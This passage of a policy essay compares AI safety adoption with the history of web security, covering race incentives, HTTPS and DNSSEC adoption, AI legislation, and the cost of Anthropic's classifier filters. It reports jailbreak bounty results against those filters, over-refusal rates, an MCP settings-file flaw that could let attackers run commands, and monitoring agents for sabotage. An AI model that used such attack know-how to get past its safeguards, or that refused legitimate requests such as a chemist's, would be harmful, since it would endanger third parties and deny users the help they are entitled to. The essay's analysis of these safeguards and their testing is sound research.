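If the catastrophe might also kill leaders and their families, they stand to lose more than their stake in the company's value, and s·H understates their reasons for caution. This is probably the best objection to the developer's case as worked above, but it works only if leaders believe that holding back would make the catastrophe less likely. In the two-player race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, both players suffer the disaster whichever of them deploys. The damage is therefore the same whether a player goes first or lets the rival do so, and it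 cancels out when the player compares the two options.

The condition also depends on the firm's estimate of Δp, since nobody knows the true figure. If the firm thought the delay would cut the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, its expected gain would fall from $1 billion to $100 million. Evidence such as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests leaves a lot of room for honest disagreement about the figure.

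Because of this uncertainty, well-meaning developers may disagree about how dangerous a new system is. The one with the lowest estimate will be the first to release it, and the more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly underestimated the danger. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Trout adds a commercial version, in which the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably also the one that most underestimates the risks. Companies would soon correct their estimates if accidents were frequent, but rare catastrophes give them little experience to learn from. Trout also argues that start-up founders tend to be overconfident, though his evidence comes from studies of entrepreneurs in general.

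Firms may not follow their own estimates consistently. Bucknall and colleagues point out that people who get used to the price of an insecure system may refuse to pay extra for a secure one, even if they would have paid the higher price had it been the only option.

Finally, the condition applies to one firm at a time, with everyone else's behaviour held fixed. For some security protocols, Δp is close to zero for the first adopter and grows as others join. In AI, a catastrophe could also ruin developers that had nothing to do with it. Suppose it would destroy three other companies, each also worth $1 trillion. The $3 billion delay would then be worth $4 billion to the four developers together, but only $1 billion to the one that has to delay.

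*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that companies in this position have a reason to coordinate, perhaps by regulating themselves. Each would still prefer the others to bear the cost. American nuclear operators overcame a similar problem after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when they realised that they were "hostages of each other" and that one careless plant could damage them all. They set up an institute to inspect and grade one another's plants, and their mutual insurer later made membership a condition of cover. Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation. But it began only after a serious accident, and it had the backing of a federal regulator that could revoke licences.

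## The case that security practices spread only when they were pushed

The third view draws on the history of web security itself, whereas the dispute so far has been about how closely AI resembles it. It holds that many security practices spread little for years after engineers had them working, and were widely adopted only when someone with influence over the industry pushed them. If that is right, the comparison supports having rules and gatekeepers for AI rather than waiting for developers to act.

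Much of the evidence comes from Bucknall and colleagues, who write about the narrower subject of protocols for AI agents. These agents are models that take actions such as sending emails or running programs.

### How HTTPS became the default

The Internet Engineering Task Force published HTTPS as a standard in 2000. For years its main users were banks and online shops, because Visa and Mastercard required merchants to adopt it. To offer HTTPS properly, a site needs a certificate that proves its identity to browsers. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) reported that fewer than 300,000 certificates existed when .com alone had 40 million registered names. Certificates then cost from $20 to almost $1,000, and installing one was difficult even for people who knew the field.

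Some large companies adopted HTTPS without any such requirement. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of HTTPS adoption*, Google took the lead between 2008 and 2012, with Twitter and Facebook following. But in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use HTTPS by default, and most smaller ones did not support it at all.

Bucknall and colleagues credit three pushes with changing this. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began issuing free certificates in 2015 and automated the process. Browsers started to warn users about unencrypted sites. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Let's Encrypt (2025) reports that it issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was issuing a million a day by September 2018.

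The table shows how adoption rose. Its Chrome figures come from Thompson, Acer and colleagues' *HTTPS by default* (2025). Its 2017 figures for traffic and page loads come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (EFF, 2017). The rows measure different things, so they do not form a single series.

| When | What the figure counts | Share using HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Page visits in Chrome | 30–45% |
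| Early 2017 | Internet traffic | About 50% |
| 2017 | Most popular websites, by default | 50% |
| Late 2017 | Page loads | 66% |
| About 2020 | Page visits in Chrome | 95–99% |
| 2025 | Visits in Chrome to public sites | 97% to over 99%, depending on the operating system |

The steep rise came while all three pushes were happening, as the third view predicts, but the dates do not show how much each contributed. In 2016, EFF also listed news about surveillance and improvements in web servers among the causes. The evidence is clearest for the federal mandate. EFF reported that 70% of federal domains supported HTTPS, compared with about 33% of the million most popular sites. But the mandate covered only the government's own websites, so it probably explains little of the rise elsewhere.

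### The last few percent

HTTPS adoption in Chrome has largely stood still since about 2020. The remaining gap matters because an attacker needs only one unencrypted visit to send someone to a malicious page. Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted visits. Thompson and colleagues say that for many of them, switching was not especially hard but had not received attention. So companies can fail to adopt even a fairly easy security measure because nobody has got round to it.

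In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before connecting to a public site without HTTPS. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the older "Not Secure" label was easy to miss and appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data. The new warnings should be fairly rare. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one a week, and *Google Chrome is done warning you about insecure websites after the fact* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Chrome will not keep repeating them for sites a user has approved.

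Google could hardly have done this in 2015, when most page visits were unencrypted. DeBlasio and colleagues write that, because so much traffic was unencrypted, a label was the strongest warning a browser could give without spoiling the user's experience. Chrome's toughest push therefore came after nearly all of the web had moved to encryption.

### Protocols that are still waiting

DNSSEC, the set of protocols for verifying the internet's directory of names, has not had a comparable push. In *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*, Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025) scanned 287.6 million domains and found that 5.5% had set it up correctly, up from the 0.6% to 1.0% that earlier researchers found in 2017.

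Default settings seem to make a large difference. Two of the twenty biggest companies that run this directory service for domain owners turn DNSSEC on by default, and about 45% of the domains at those two companies have it. At GoDaddy, the largest of the twenty, only 0.2% do. Many of the others either do not offer DNSSEC or treat it as an advanced or premium feature. The companies that turn it on by default may have different customers from the rest, so the default may not explain the whole gap. Small discounts may help too. The Swiss registry takes one franc a year off the price of each protected domain, and Swiss firms are unusually common among those that have automated part of the setup.

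Two other protocols have spread further. IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses, became a standard in 1998 and now reaches about 50% of users. It is not mainly a security measure, but it has faced the same kind of obstacle. It does not work directly with the old system, so early adopters had significant costs.

The other concerns internet routing. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and the original protocol gives them no way to verify these announcements, so a false one can send traffic to the wrong place. Chan, Dash and colleagues noted in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols* (2006) that several secure designs existed but that there had been little progress in getting them adopted. Twenty years later, Bucknall and colleagues report that a system for checking who is entitled to announce an address has only recently reached 50% coverage.

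### Critical mass

Ozment and Schechter explain such delays with a simple model. A user adopts a protocol only if its benefit exceeds the cost of adopting it, and the benefit depends on the fraction of users who have already adopted. When that fraction is small, the benefit may be close to zero, so firms wait for one another. Once adoption passes the point where the benefit overtakes the cost, called the tipping point or critical mass, it continues without further help.

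For B(x) they use the formula

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

and M is the benefit to each user once everyone has adopted. Each new adopter raises the benefit, but by less than the one before. Suppose, with invented figures, that a protocol would be worth $300 to each user at full adoption and costs $200 to install. In hundreds of dollars, M is 3 and c is 2, which puts the tipping point at (e² − 1)/(e³ − 1), or about 33% of users. If a subsidy cuts the cost to $100, the tipping point falls to about 9%. Halving the cost has reduced the number of users someone must win over by almost three quarters. This may be part of the reason a free service such as Let's Encrypt could have such a large effect.

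Protocols that prove who sent a message face an extra difficulty, because they are of little use to early adopters and become more useful only as other people join. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. If he accepts unsigned messages, a forger can fool him by leaving out the signature. If he rejects them, he loses contact with everyone who has not adopted the protocol.

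Governments or industries can push a protocol past the tipping point by requiring everyone to adopt it, or just enough users that the rest will follow. They can also subsidise the protocol, bundle it with something people already want, or organise a group to adopt it together. The card companies' rule was a partial mandate, but Ozment and Schechter judged in 2006 that it had not taken HTTPS past the tipping point.

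Some security practices don't need this help. SSH, which lets people control a distant computer over an encrypted connection, largely replaced an insecure tool called telnet. In *Lessons from the Success of SSH*, Rosasco and Larochelle found that SSH did the same job as telnet and was easier to use, and that network effects did little to hold it back. People mostly used it to reach computers inside their own organisation, so an organisation that switched got almost the full benefit immediately.

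SSH is a counterexample to the claim that security practices spread only when someone pushes them. The claim is more defensible if it covers only practices that give early adopters little protection or that mostly protect other people. Guarding model weights may be more like SSH, because a developer gains from protecting its own property whatever its rivals do.

### Possible pushes in AI

The parallel with internet protocols is closest for AI agents. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to outside tools. About fifteen months later, there were more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the programs that make tools available to agents. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

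MCP's early design choices are already proving hard to undo. In a study cited by Bucknall and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues tested servers that control who may connect to them and found that 96.6% had flaws in their registration method. The November 2025 version of MCP adopted a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so existing software would still work. In April 2026, OX Security reported another weakness that could let an attacker run commands on a user's computer by tampering with a settings file. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing server of the affected type from starting in its usual way. Anthropic replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in MCP itself and that application developers were responsible for the safeguards.

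Bucknall and colleagues suggest an equivalent for each of the pushes that helped HTTPS spread. Someone could provide free, automated tools for checking MCP servers. The official software for building MCP programs could warn users by default when an agent connects to an unverified server. Government agencies or big companies could insist on certification for their most important servers. But none of this works until engineers have defined the secure behaviour in the protocol, and they have not done so for many critical features.

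A safety filter on a frontier model works equally well whether or not rivals have one, so there may be no critical mass beyond which the remaining developers adopt it on their own. A safety measure might become easier to afford once most rivals have it, since fewer customers could leave for a less careful company, but the last developer without it might then attract the most business. A subsidy or partial mandate for an internet protocol could end once adoption had started, whereas a rule for frontier developers would probably have to remain in force.

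### What the laws require and omit

Lawmakers have begun to write such rules, largely by copying what companies were already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares six American state bills with the EU's rules, the Seoul promises and a proposal from Anthropic. All of them would have developers write a safety framework, publish it (sometimes with parts removed), assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them.

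New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and a model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest duties, and regulators can also designate smaller models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect their systems against attack. The EU Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Illinois has approved SB 315, which is similar to California's law but has a stronger rule on outside evaluation.

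| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Required | Required, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

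The three American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The EU code exempts a developer from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the developer cannot find suitable experts.

More demanding proposals have mostly failed. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on companies that supplied the computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Drafts of both SB 53 and RAISE required outside evaluation, but the final versions dropped the requirement, which had met fierce opposition in New York. CSIS observes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that reflected industry practice became law.

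These laws should therefore have the most effect on companies that lag behind. They do much less to make the leaders more cautious, because each developer still largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

Courts may also add some pressure, since they can treat industry standards as evidence of reasonable care. Texas goes further and gives companies a legal defence if they follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* (Future of Privacy Forum). But meeting the standard may not be enough. In the product liability cases Fryc cites, companies that had followed industry standards still faced punitive damages, for example because they knew about a remaining danger and did not warn anyone. Developers therefore have a reason to keep up with common practice, and some reason to act on dangers that only they know about.

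Much of the federal effort has gone into limiting state laws. CSIS reports that Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a light national framework that would override them. There was still no federal framework in June 2026. CSIS suggests that the state laws could serve as a blueprint for one. But a federal law that overrode them and required less of developers would remove some of the push that states now provide.

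### Supervised self-regulation

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026), a student at Harvard Law School, proposes a middle course between voluntary promises and detailed legislation. The model comes from American finance, where brokerage firms must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that writes and enforces rules for its members. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and can change them.

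For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above a certain size to join a similar body. Thomas would build it from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that already includes every major frontier developer except xAI. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. Members' fees would pay staff market wages, which a government regulator might struggle to match.

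Minor changes, such as an updated test, could take effect immediately, though the agency could suspend them. Larger rules would need public comment and the agency's approval. If a new model scored above a set level on a test for biological risk, for example, the developer would have to submit the results of further safety tests before release. If it released the model without submitting them, the body could fine it and suspend the model.

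This is attractive because everyone would have to meet the same standard, so no member would lose business to another by being careful. The law would also protect members from antitrust claims when they agreed on safety rules. The risk of such claims is an obstacle to purely voluntary coordination.

Thomas acknowledges that companies might capture the body. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, whereas an AI equivalent might have a dozen, each with great political influence. Thomas responds that a dozen companies would be easier to watch, and proposes strong independent directors and protection for whistleblowers. This is only partly reassuring, because if each company has a seat, preventing capture depends heavily on the number of independent directors and on the agency's willingness to overrule the board. The proposal also needs an act of Congress, so it cannot avoid the political fight over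 federal AI rules.

### Who could act as gatekeeper

A gatekeeper can sometimes force a security change without a new law. In *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (December 2026), Google said that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting certificates that depend on a widely used type of digital key. Chrome will show a full-page warning on affected sites that have not replaced their certificates. The change is part of a move towards encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Google can set the date because websites depend on reaching Chrome's users much more than Google depends on any one website.

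Cloud providers are the most obvious candidates in AI, because a developer that rents computing power cannot train a large model without them. SB 1047 would have made operators of computing clusters check who their customers were, but California's later law dropped this requirement. A cloud provider acting alone would have weaker incentives than Chrome did, because turning away a frontier developer could cost it a great deal of revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build their own models, so a rival might suspect that their safety conditions were meant to hold it back. A developer with its own data centres could ignore those conditions.

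Large customers could make safety measures a condition of purchase. The federal HTTPS mandate was similar in that the government applied it to its own websites and did not need to regulate anyone else's. But customers can require only measures they know how to specify, and they have more reason to care about a model's reliability than about harm to third parties.

Governments have more power and have begun to use a little of it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, now has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, the White House considered making such reviews compulsory, but the order it issued in June kept them voluntary. That month it also used export controls to block non-US citizens' access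 to Mythos and a related model, Fable. So the government can restrict a model quickly when it sees a threat to national security. But CSIS does not describe any American government publishing a security requirement in advance and shutting out whoever misses the deadline, as Chrome does.

### What the first adopters contributed

Defenders of voluntary adoption have a good reply to much of this, because Netscape developed the encryption behind HTTPS before any government required it, and Google, Twitter and Facebook encrypted their services before Let's Encrypt existed. Aas, who heads the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, says in *A Note from our Executive Director* (2025) that 39% of page loads were already encrypted when the service began, and does not claim all the credit for what followed. Without those early adopters, regulators would have had no tested practice to require, and a browser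 that warned about unencrypted sites would have warned about nearly every site.

Safety frameworks have spread in a similar way, from Anthropic to its rivals and then into state law, roughly as Karnofsky hoped. The failure of SB 1047, which would have required more than companies were doing, fits the same pattern.

The reply works less well for measures that companies have never adopted or have abandoned. Many draft bills require outside evaluation, but legislators have often dropped the requirement because of industry opposition. Pause commitments are in a worse position, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company deletes its promise to stop, as Anthropic did in 2026, the law can no longer enforce it.

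## How much the measures cost

The sceptics' case depends heavily on the belief that security was cheap and frontier safety is expensive, which would mean a small C for security practices and a large C for safety measures in the adoption condition. But C can stand for money and computing power, for things the product can no longer do, or for time, and a measure's C may be small in one of these and large in another. Technology firms have sometimes paid heavily for security, and one prominent AI safeguard now costs very little to run. The sceptics have a stronger case on time.

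### The Windows halt of 2002

In early 2002 Microsoft stopped work on Windows to look for security flaws. Bill Gates, then its chairman, described the halt in a July e-mail to customers, archived on a mailing list (KCLUG, 2002). More than 8,500 engineers put their development work aside while the company examined millions of lines of Windows code. Every Windows engineer also took special training in writing secure software. Microsoft had expected the work to take 30 days, but it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. A timeline from the trade publication eWeek adds that Microsoft pulled more than 70 development teams off their projects and in March delayed the next version of Windows for servers.

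$100 million divided among 8,500 engineers is about $11,800 each, or roughly two months' pay for someone earning $70,000 a year. So the figure probably covers little beyond wages, and leaves out whatever Microsoft lost by selling the new version later. But Gates was writing to customers and had a reason to make the effort sound impressive. One member of the mailing list suspected the e-mail was the start of a $100 million marketing campaign.

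Gates had given the business reason in a January memo to all staff. According to Redmond Magazine's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002), he warned that without trustworthy software, people would be unwilling or unable to use the rest of Microsoft's work. Some customers had already reconsidered Microsoft's web server because of two worms (programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer) that hit the company's products in 2001, the security engineer Michael Howard recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022). Late in 2001, Microsoft also tried halting work on a smaller product, its .NET software for building applications, after the team found worrying bugs.

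Abreu (2002), in *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln*, reported Gates saying that the expense of the Windows halt was paying off in better products. Three years later, Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, had some evidence for this. The version of Windows that Microsoft had delayed had fewer and less severe security flaws than its predecessor, and its web server had needed only one security bulletin in two years. They concluded that the benefits of secure software, such as fewer patches and more satisfied customers, outweighed the costs. Both worked for Microsoft, and they cautioned that the numbers were still small.

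The halt was expensive partly because it came late in the product's development. Lipner and Howard write that the 2002 reviews squeezed work that belonged at every stage into a short period. Microsoft then made that work part of its normal process. Engineers analysed likely threats when they designed a product and scanned the code for flaws as they wrote it, and a separate team did a final review two to six months before completion. AI developers can similarly save time by testing a model during training instead of leaving all the testing until the end.

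Microsoft once halted work on Windows, its main product, for two months to improve security, although no law required it. The company could expect to keep much of the benefit, because security flaws were putting off its own customers. It also risked relatively little business by stopping, because Windows had few serious rivals on desktop computers.

### Slower processors after Spectre and Meltdown

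Security can also make a product worse. Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in computer processors that became public in January 2018. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces, which a malicious program can use to work out data it shouldn't have access to. The flaws affected processors from all the major manufacturers, and the fixes made those processors somewhat slower.

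*Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2018) tested the fixes on a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. On the standard version of the Linux operating system, opening network connections became 15% to 21% slower and writing to disk 33% to 50% slower. These tests were deliberately bad cases; the disk test wrote a file one byte at a time. But more realistic jobs also slowed, image processing by 21% and training a small AI model by 16%. Most of that loss remained even with the software fixes switched off, because it came from an update to the processor's internal code.

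Within four years, better hardware had removed part of the slowdown. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) compared several generations of processors. On work that relies heavily on the operating system, the slowdown fell from over 30% to under 3%, mainly because newer processors no longer needed the fixes that caused the largest slowdowns. For JavaScript, the language that runs inside web pages, it stayed at around 20%, and even the newest processors were still vulnerable to the attacks that the JavaScript fixes prevented.

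Firms may also drop a protection that keeps slowing down their products. In 2025 Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, disabled some Spectre protections for Intel's graphics processors. PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20 percent* explains that the change would speed up only certain computing programs on Linux, by up to a fifth. The security teams at Intel and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, reasoned that fixes elsewhere in the operating system already dealt with Spectre, so the extra ones added too little security to justify the lost speed. Schneier (2025) agreed in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, writing that these attacks are hard to carry out and that attackers have much easier options.

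In the adoption condition, C was still high, but the other fixes had made Δp very small, so Ubuntu's decision looks sensible. The same reasoning could lead an AI developer to remove a safeguard, but the developer would usually have much less evidence of how far its other safeguards had already reduced the risk.

### Anthropic's filters

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers added about as much to the cost of running a model as the Spectre fixes added to the cost of some computing jobs. These classifiers are AI-based filters that monitor conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and stop any that turn to prohibited subjects, such as making chemical weapons.

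In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden subjects. The permitted subjects include explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include acquiring restricted chemicals. The researchers had a language model write sample questions and answers of both kinds, varied them by translating and rephrasing, and trained two filters on them. One filter checked each request. The other checked the answer as Claude wrote it, so it could stop an answer partway through.

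An early prototype of Anthropic's filters refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, which made it far too cautious to sell. The researchers then expanded the list of permitted subjects and adjusted the filters' thresholds. With the improved version, Claude refused only 0.38 percentage points more conversations than it did without the filters, or about 19 more in a sample of 5,000. The improved version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

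Sharma and colleagues also found that larger filters generally performed better, so it seemed that stronger protection would need more computing. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, largely avoided this problem by using the expensive filter on only a few conversations. If a first check costs c₁ per conversation and passes a fraction p of conversations to a second check that costs c₂, the average cost is

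c₁ + p·c₂

In the first two-stage design, a small AI model did the first check at about a third of the cost of the second, and passed on about 10% of conversations. The average cost per conversation was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of the second check, and more than three quarters of it came from the first check.

The final design replaced that small model with a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers Claude already computes while it writes an answer. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word, while even a small separate model needs about 8 billion, so c₁ is almost zero. The probe passed on about 5.5% of conversations, so the average cost fell to about 0.055 times c₂. That is roughly an eighth of what it had been, which matches the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report.

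The table shows the results for each design. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To count as useful, an answer had to score at least half as high for detail as an answer from a model without safeguards.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious flaws found | Real traffic refused |
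|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on request and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small model first | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic reports that, between the two published versions, extra computing fell from 23.7% to about 1% and wrongly refused requests fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. The computing figures fit the table, since 3.5% of 23.7% is a little under 1%. The two-stage design explains little of the improvement in refusals, because a later build of the older design had already reduced them to 0.073%. However, the 0.38% came from a filter that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons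 as well, it refused about 1.74% of traffic. The fall in refusals for filters with similar coverage was therefore larger than Anthropic's summary suggests.

The evidence on protection is encouraging but weaker. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate. With numbers this small, much of the difference could be luck. The 4.4% success rate for the 2025 version can't be compared directly with any figure for the final system, because the two papers measured protection differently. No tester found an attack on the final system that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the bounty programme had found one against the earlier two-stage design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

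An average refusal rate can also hide large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and the later probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did. A chemist might therefore be refused much more often than the typical customer, even if only one request in 2,000 is refused overall.

The 1% also excludes the staff time spent running the filters across the company. According to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, engineers had to keep changing Anthropic's production systems as the filters changed, and staff had to decide which customers could have exemptions. The executive responsible for the safety policy met regularly with people from many departments to coordinate this. Karnofsky does not estimate the cost of the work. Anyone can now read how the two-stage design works,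 but much of this staff work would be hard to pass on to a rival because each company has its own systems and customers.

Even so, the filters are a good example of the cheap measures Karnofsky hopes rivals will copy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he argues that a developer can get large benefits for "very small amounts" of safety tax. OpenAI already uses something similar. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it runs a fast check on the topic of a conversation and uses a more expensive one only when necessary. This suggests that the approach is practical for more than one developer, though it does not show that either company copied the other.

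### Testing and delay

Testing can take little time and money if many people can do it at once. In the bounty programme for the 2025 prototype, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to break the filters, which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. Anthropic paid them $95,000 in total, a small sum for a frontier developer. The final 2026 design went through about 1,700 hours of such testing and also ran in the background on real traffic for a month. That month did not delay a release, because the model was already on sale.

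Other tests take a long time however many people work on them. Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests are an example. The company turned on stricter safeguards in May 2025, and Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If it had held back its models until the evidence was clear, it would have waited at least that long, but it kept selling them with the safeguards on. Filters that use little computing can therefore save time too, because they let a developer take precautions while a question is still open, though they only help with dangers that a filter can catch.

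For dangers that require waiting, the cost depends on the size of the business and on what customers do in the meantime. Suppose a developer has monthly revenue R, and a new model would raise that revenue by a fraction g. If the developer delays the model by a month, it loses g·R in revenue it would otherwise have had. It may also lose a fraction l of its existing business to rivals for T months. The total loss is

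g·R + l·R·T

The following figures are invented, but they show which assumptions matter most. Suppose R is $5 billion, g is 20%, and any customers who leave stay away for a year. The delay then costs $1 billion if nobody leaves, $2.2 billion if 2% of the business goes to rivals, and $7 billion if 10% does. The $3 billion delay in the worked case of the trillion-dollar developer would mean a little over 3% of the business going to rivals.

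This estimate counts revenue instead of profit, so it overstates the loss by whatever the developer saves on computing. It also leaves out the value of using the new model in the developer's own research, and including that would raise the cost. In the adoption condition, g·R is part of C, while l·R·T is part of K and depends on whether rivals also wait. Most of the uncertainty is in l. A developer that expects customers to leave quickly will expect even a short delay to be very expensive, whether or not those customers would really leave.

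Karnofsky discusses a much longer delay. As he understands Anthropic's previous policy, the company would have had to protect the weights of sufficiently capable models against state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought such models might well arrive within about two years. He sees no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He does not think Anthropic should do either while its rivals continue development. If they kept improving their models, a two-year pause would probably cost far more than 24 times the monthly estimate, because customers would have more reason to leave as the gap widened.

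### What engineering can make cheaper

The filters became cheap because dangerous requests are rare and a quick check can set most harmless conversations aside. Other safeguards that need a close look at only a few cases could become cheaper in the same way. Monitoring AI agents for signs of sabotage might be one, if a simple check can pick out most suspicious behaviour.

Engineering helps less when the dangerous use of a model closely resembles the useful one. A filter can block questions about making chemical weapons and still leave nearly all of chemistry available. Hacking is probably harder to filter, because defenders of computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. A better filter would make fewer mistakes, but some requests would still be ambiguous. The developer would then have to refuse some legitimate customers, verify customers' identities, or accept some risk.

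Delay is inherently expensive. Better methods can shorten the tests, and starting them earlier can reduce the wait, as Microsoft learned with Windows. But each remaining month of delay costs whatever the model would have earned in that month, and that amount rises as the business grows. It is harder to say whether protection against state attackers is also inherently expensive. Research might eventually make it affordable, much as new processors reduced the slowdown from some of the Spectre fixes, but the persistent slowdown in JavaScript is a reason not to count on this.

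If expense was the main reason other developers did not have these filters, more of them should install one now that the extra computing has fallen to about 1% and the design is public. If they still do not, the obstacle is more likely to be the organisational work, or the fact that most of the benefit goes to other people.

Outsiders would need separate refusal rates for chemists, biologists and security researchers to judge how much capability the measures take away, since an average over all users is a poor guide to these groups. To show how much time the measures take, developers could publish when testing began and ended, and whether it delayed the release. The best evidence of what a delay costs in sales would come from a developer that announced a postponement for safety reasons and then reported its sales alongside those of its rivals over the same months. Even that would be hard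 to interpret, because customers might have left for a better model anyway.

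## Whether outsiders can tell that a measure is in place

Anyone can find out in seconds whether a website encrypts its connections. The browser requests the site's certificate, checks that a recognised authority issued it for that address, and makes the site prove that it holds the matching secret key. A site without the key fails the check, so the result doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. Researchers can run similar checks on a huge scale, as Misell and colleagues did for DNSSEC.

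In the adoption condition, v is therefore close to 100% for encryption and much lower for a frontier developer's testing or internal security. But outsiders can't see most of the security inside an ordinary firm either. A customer can see that an online shop encrypts its connections, but not how it stores passwords or how quickly it repairs known flaws. HTTPS and two-factor login are unusually visible, which may be partly why they spread.

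Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that buyers won't pay more for a secure product if they can't tell which products are secure, so a firm that spends money on security is at a disadvantage. He borrowed the idea from the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars. The seller knows whether a car is sound but the buyer doesn't, so the buyer won't pay extra for a sound one, and owners of sound cars have little reason to sell.

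Suppose, with invented figures, that customers would pay $120 a month for a product they knew to be secure and $100 for one they knew to be insecure, and that security costs the firm $10 a month per customer. A customer can tell the difference with probability v, and otherwise pays the same average price for either product. Security therefore raises the firm's average monthly revenue per customer by v × $20, which exceeds the $10 cost only if v is above 50%. If v is lower, firms will sell insecure products even though every customer values security at twice what it costs.

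Anderson was wary of the obvious remedy, which is to have an expert certify the product. The American government had once evaluated products it meant to use itself, so it had good reason to be strict. In later European and international schemes, the vendor paid for the evaluation and could look for a lenient evaluator. AI companies that choose their own reviewers could also look for lenient ones.

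### What there is to find out

People who ask whether a frontier developer is "doing safety" may want to know whether it took a particular step, whether it did so competently, or whether its models are safe as a result. Who can answer these questions depends on the measure.

| Measure | Who can tell whether it is in place | Who can tell whether the developer did it well |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Anyone | Anyone can judge the text, but mainly insiders see whether staff follow it |
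| Filter on questions about weapons | Anyone with an account, roughly | Skilled testers with plenty of time |
| Capability tests before release | Readers of the model report, if they trust the developer | Evaluators who can see the methods and full results |
| Protection of model weights | Staff and visiting auditors | People whom the developer allows to attack its systems |

Even the developer is sometimes wrong about whether a measure is in place. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). By contrast, if a website's encryption stopped working, visitors' browsers would warn them almost immediately.

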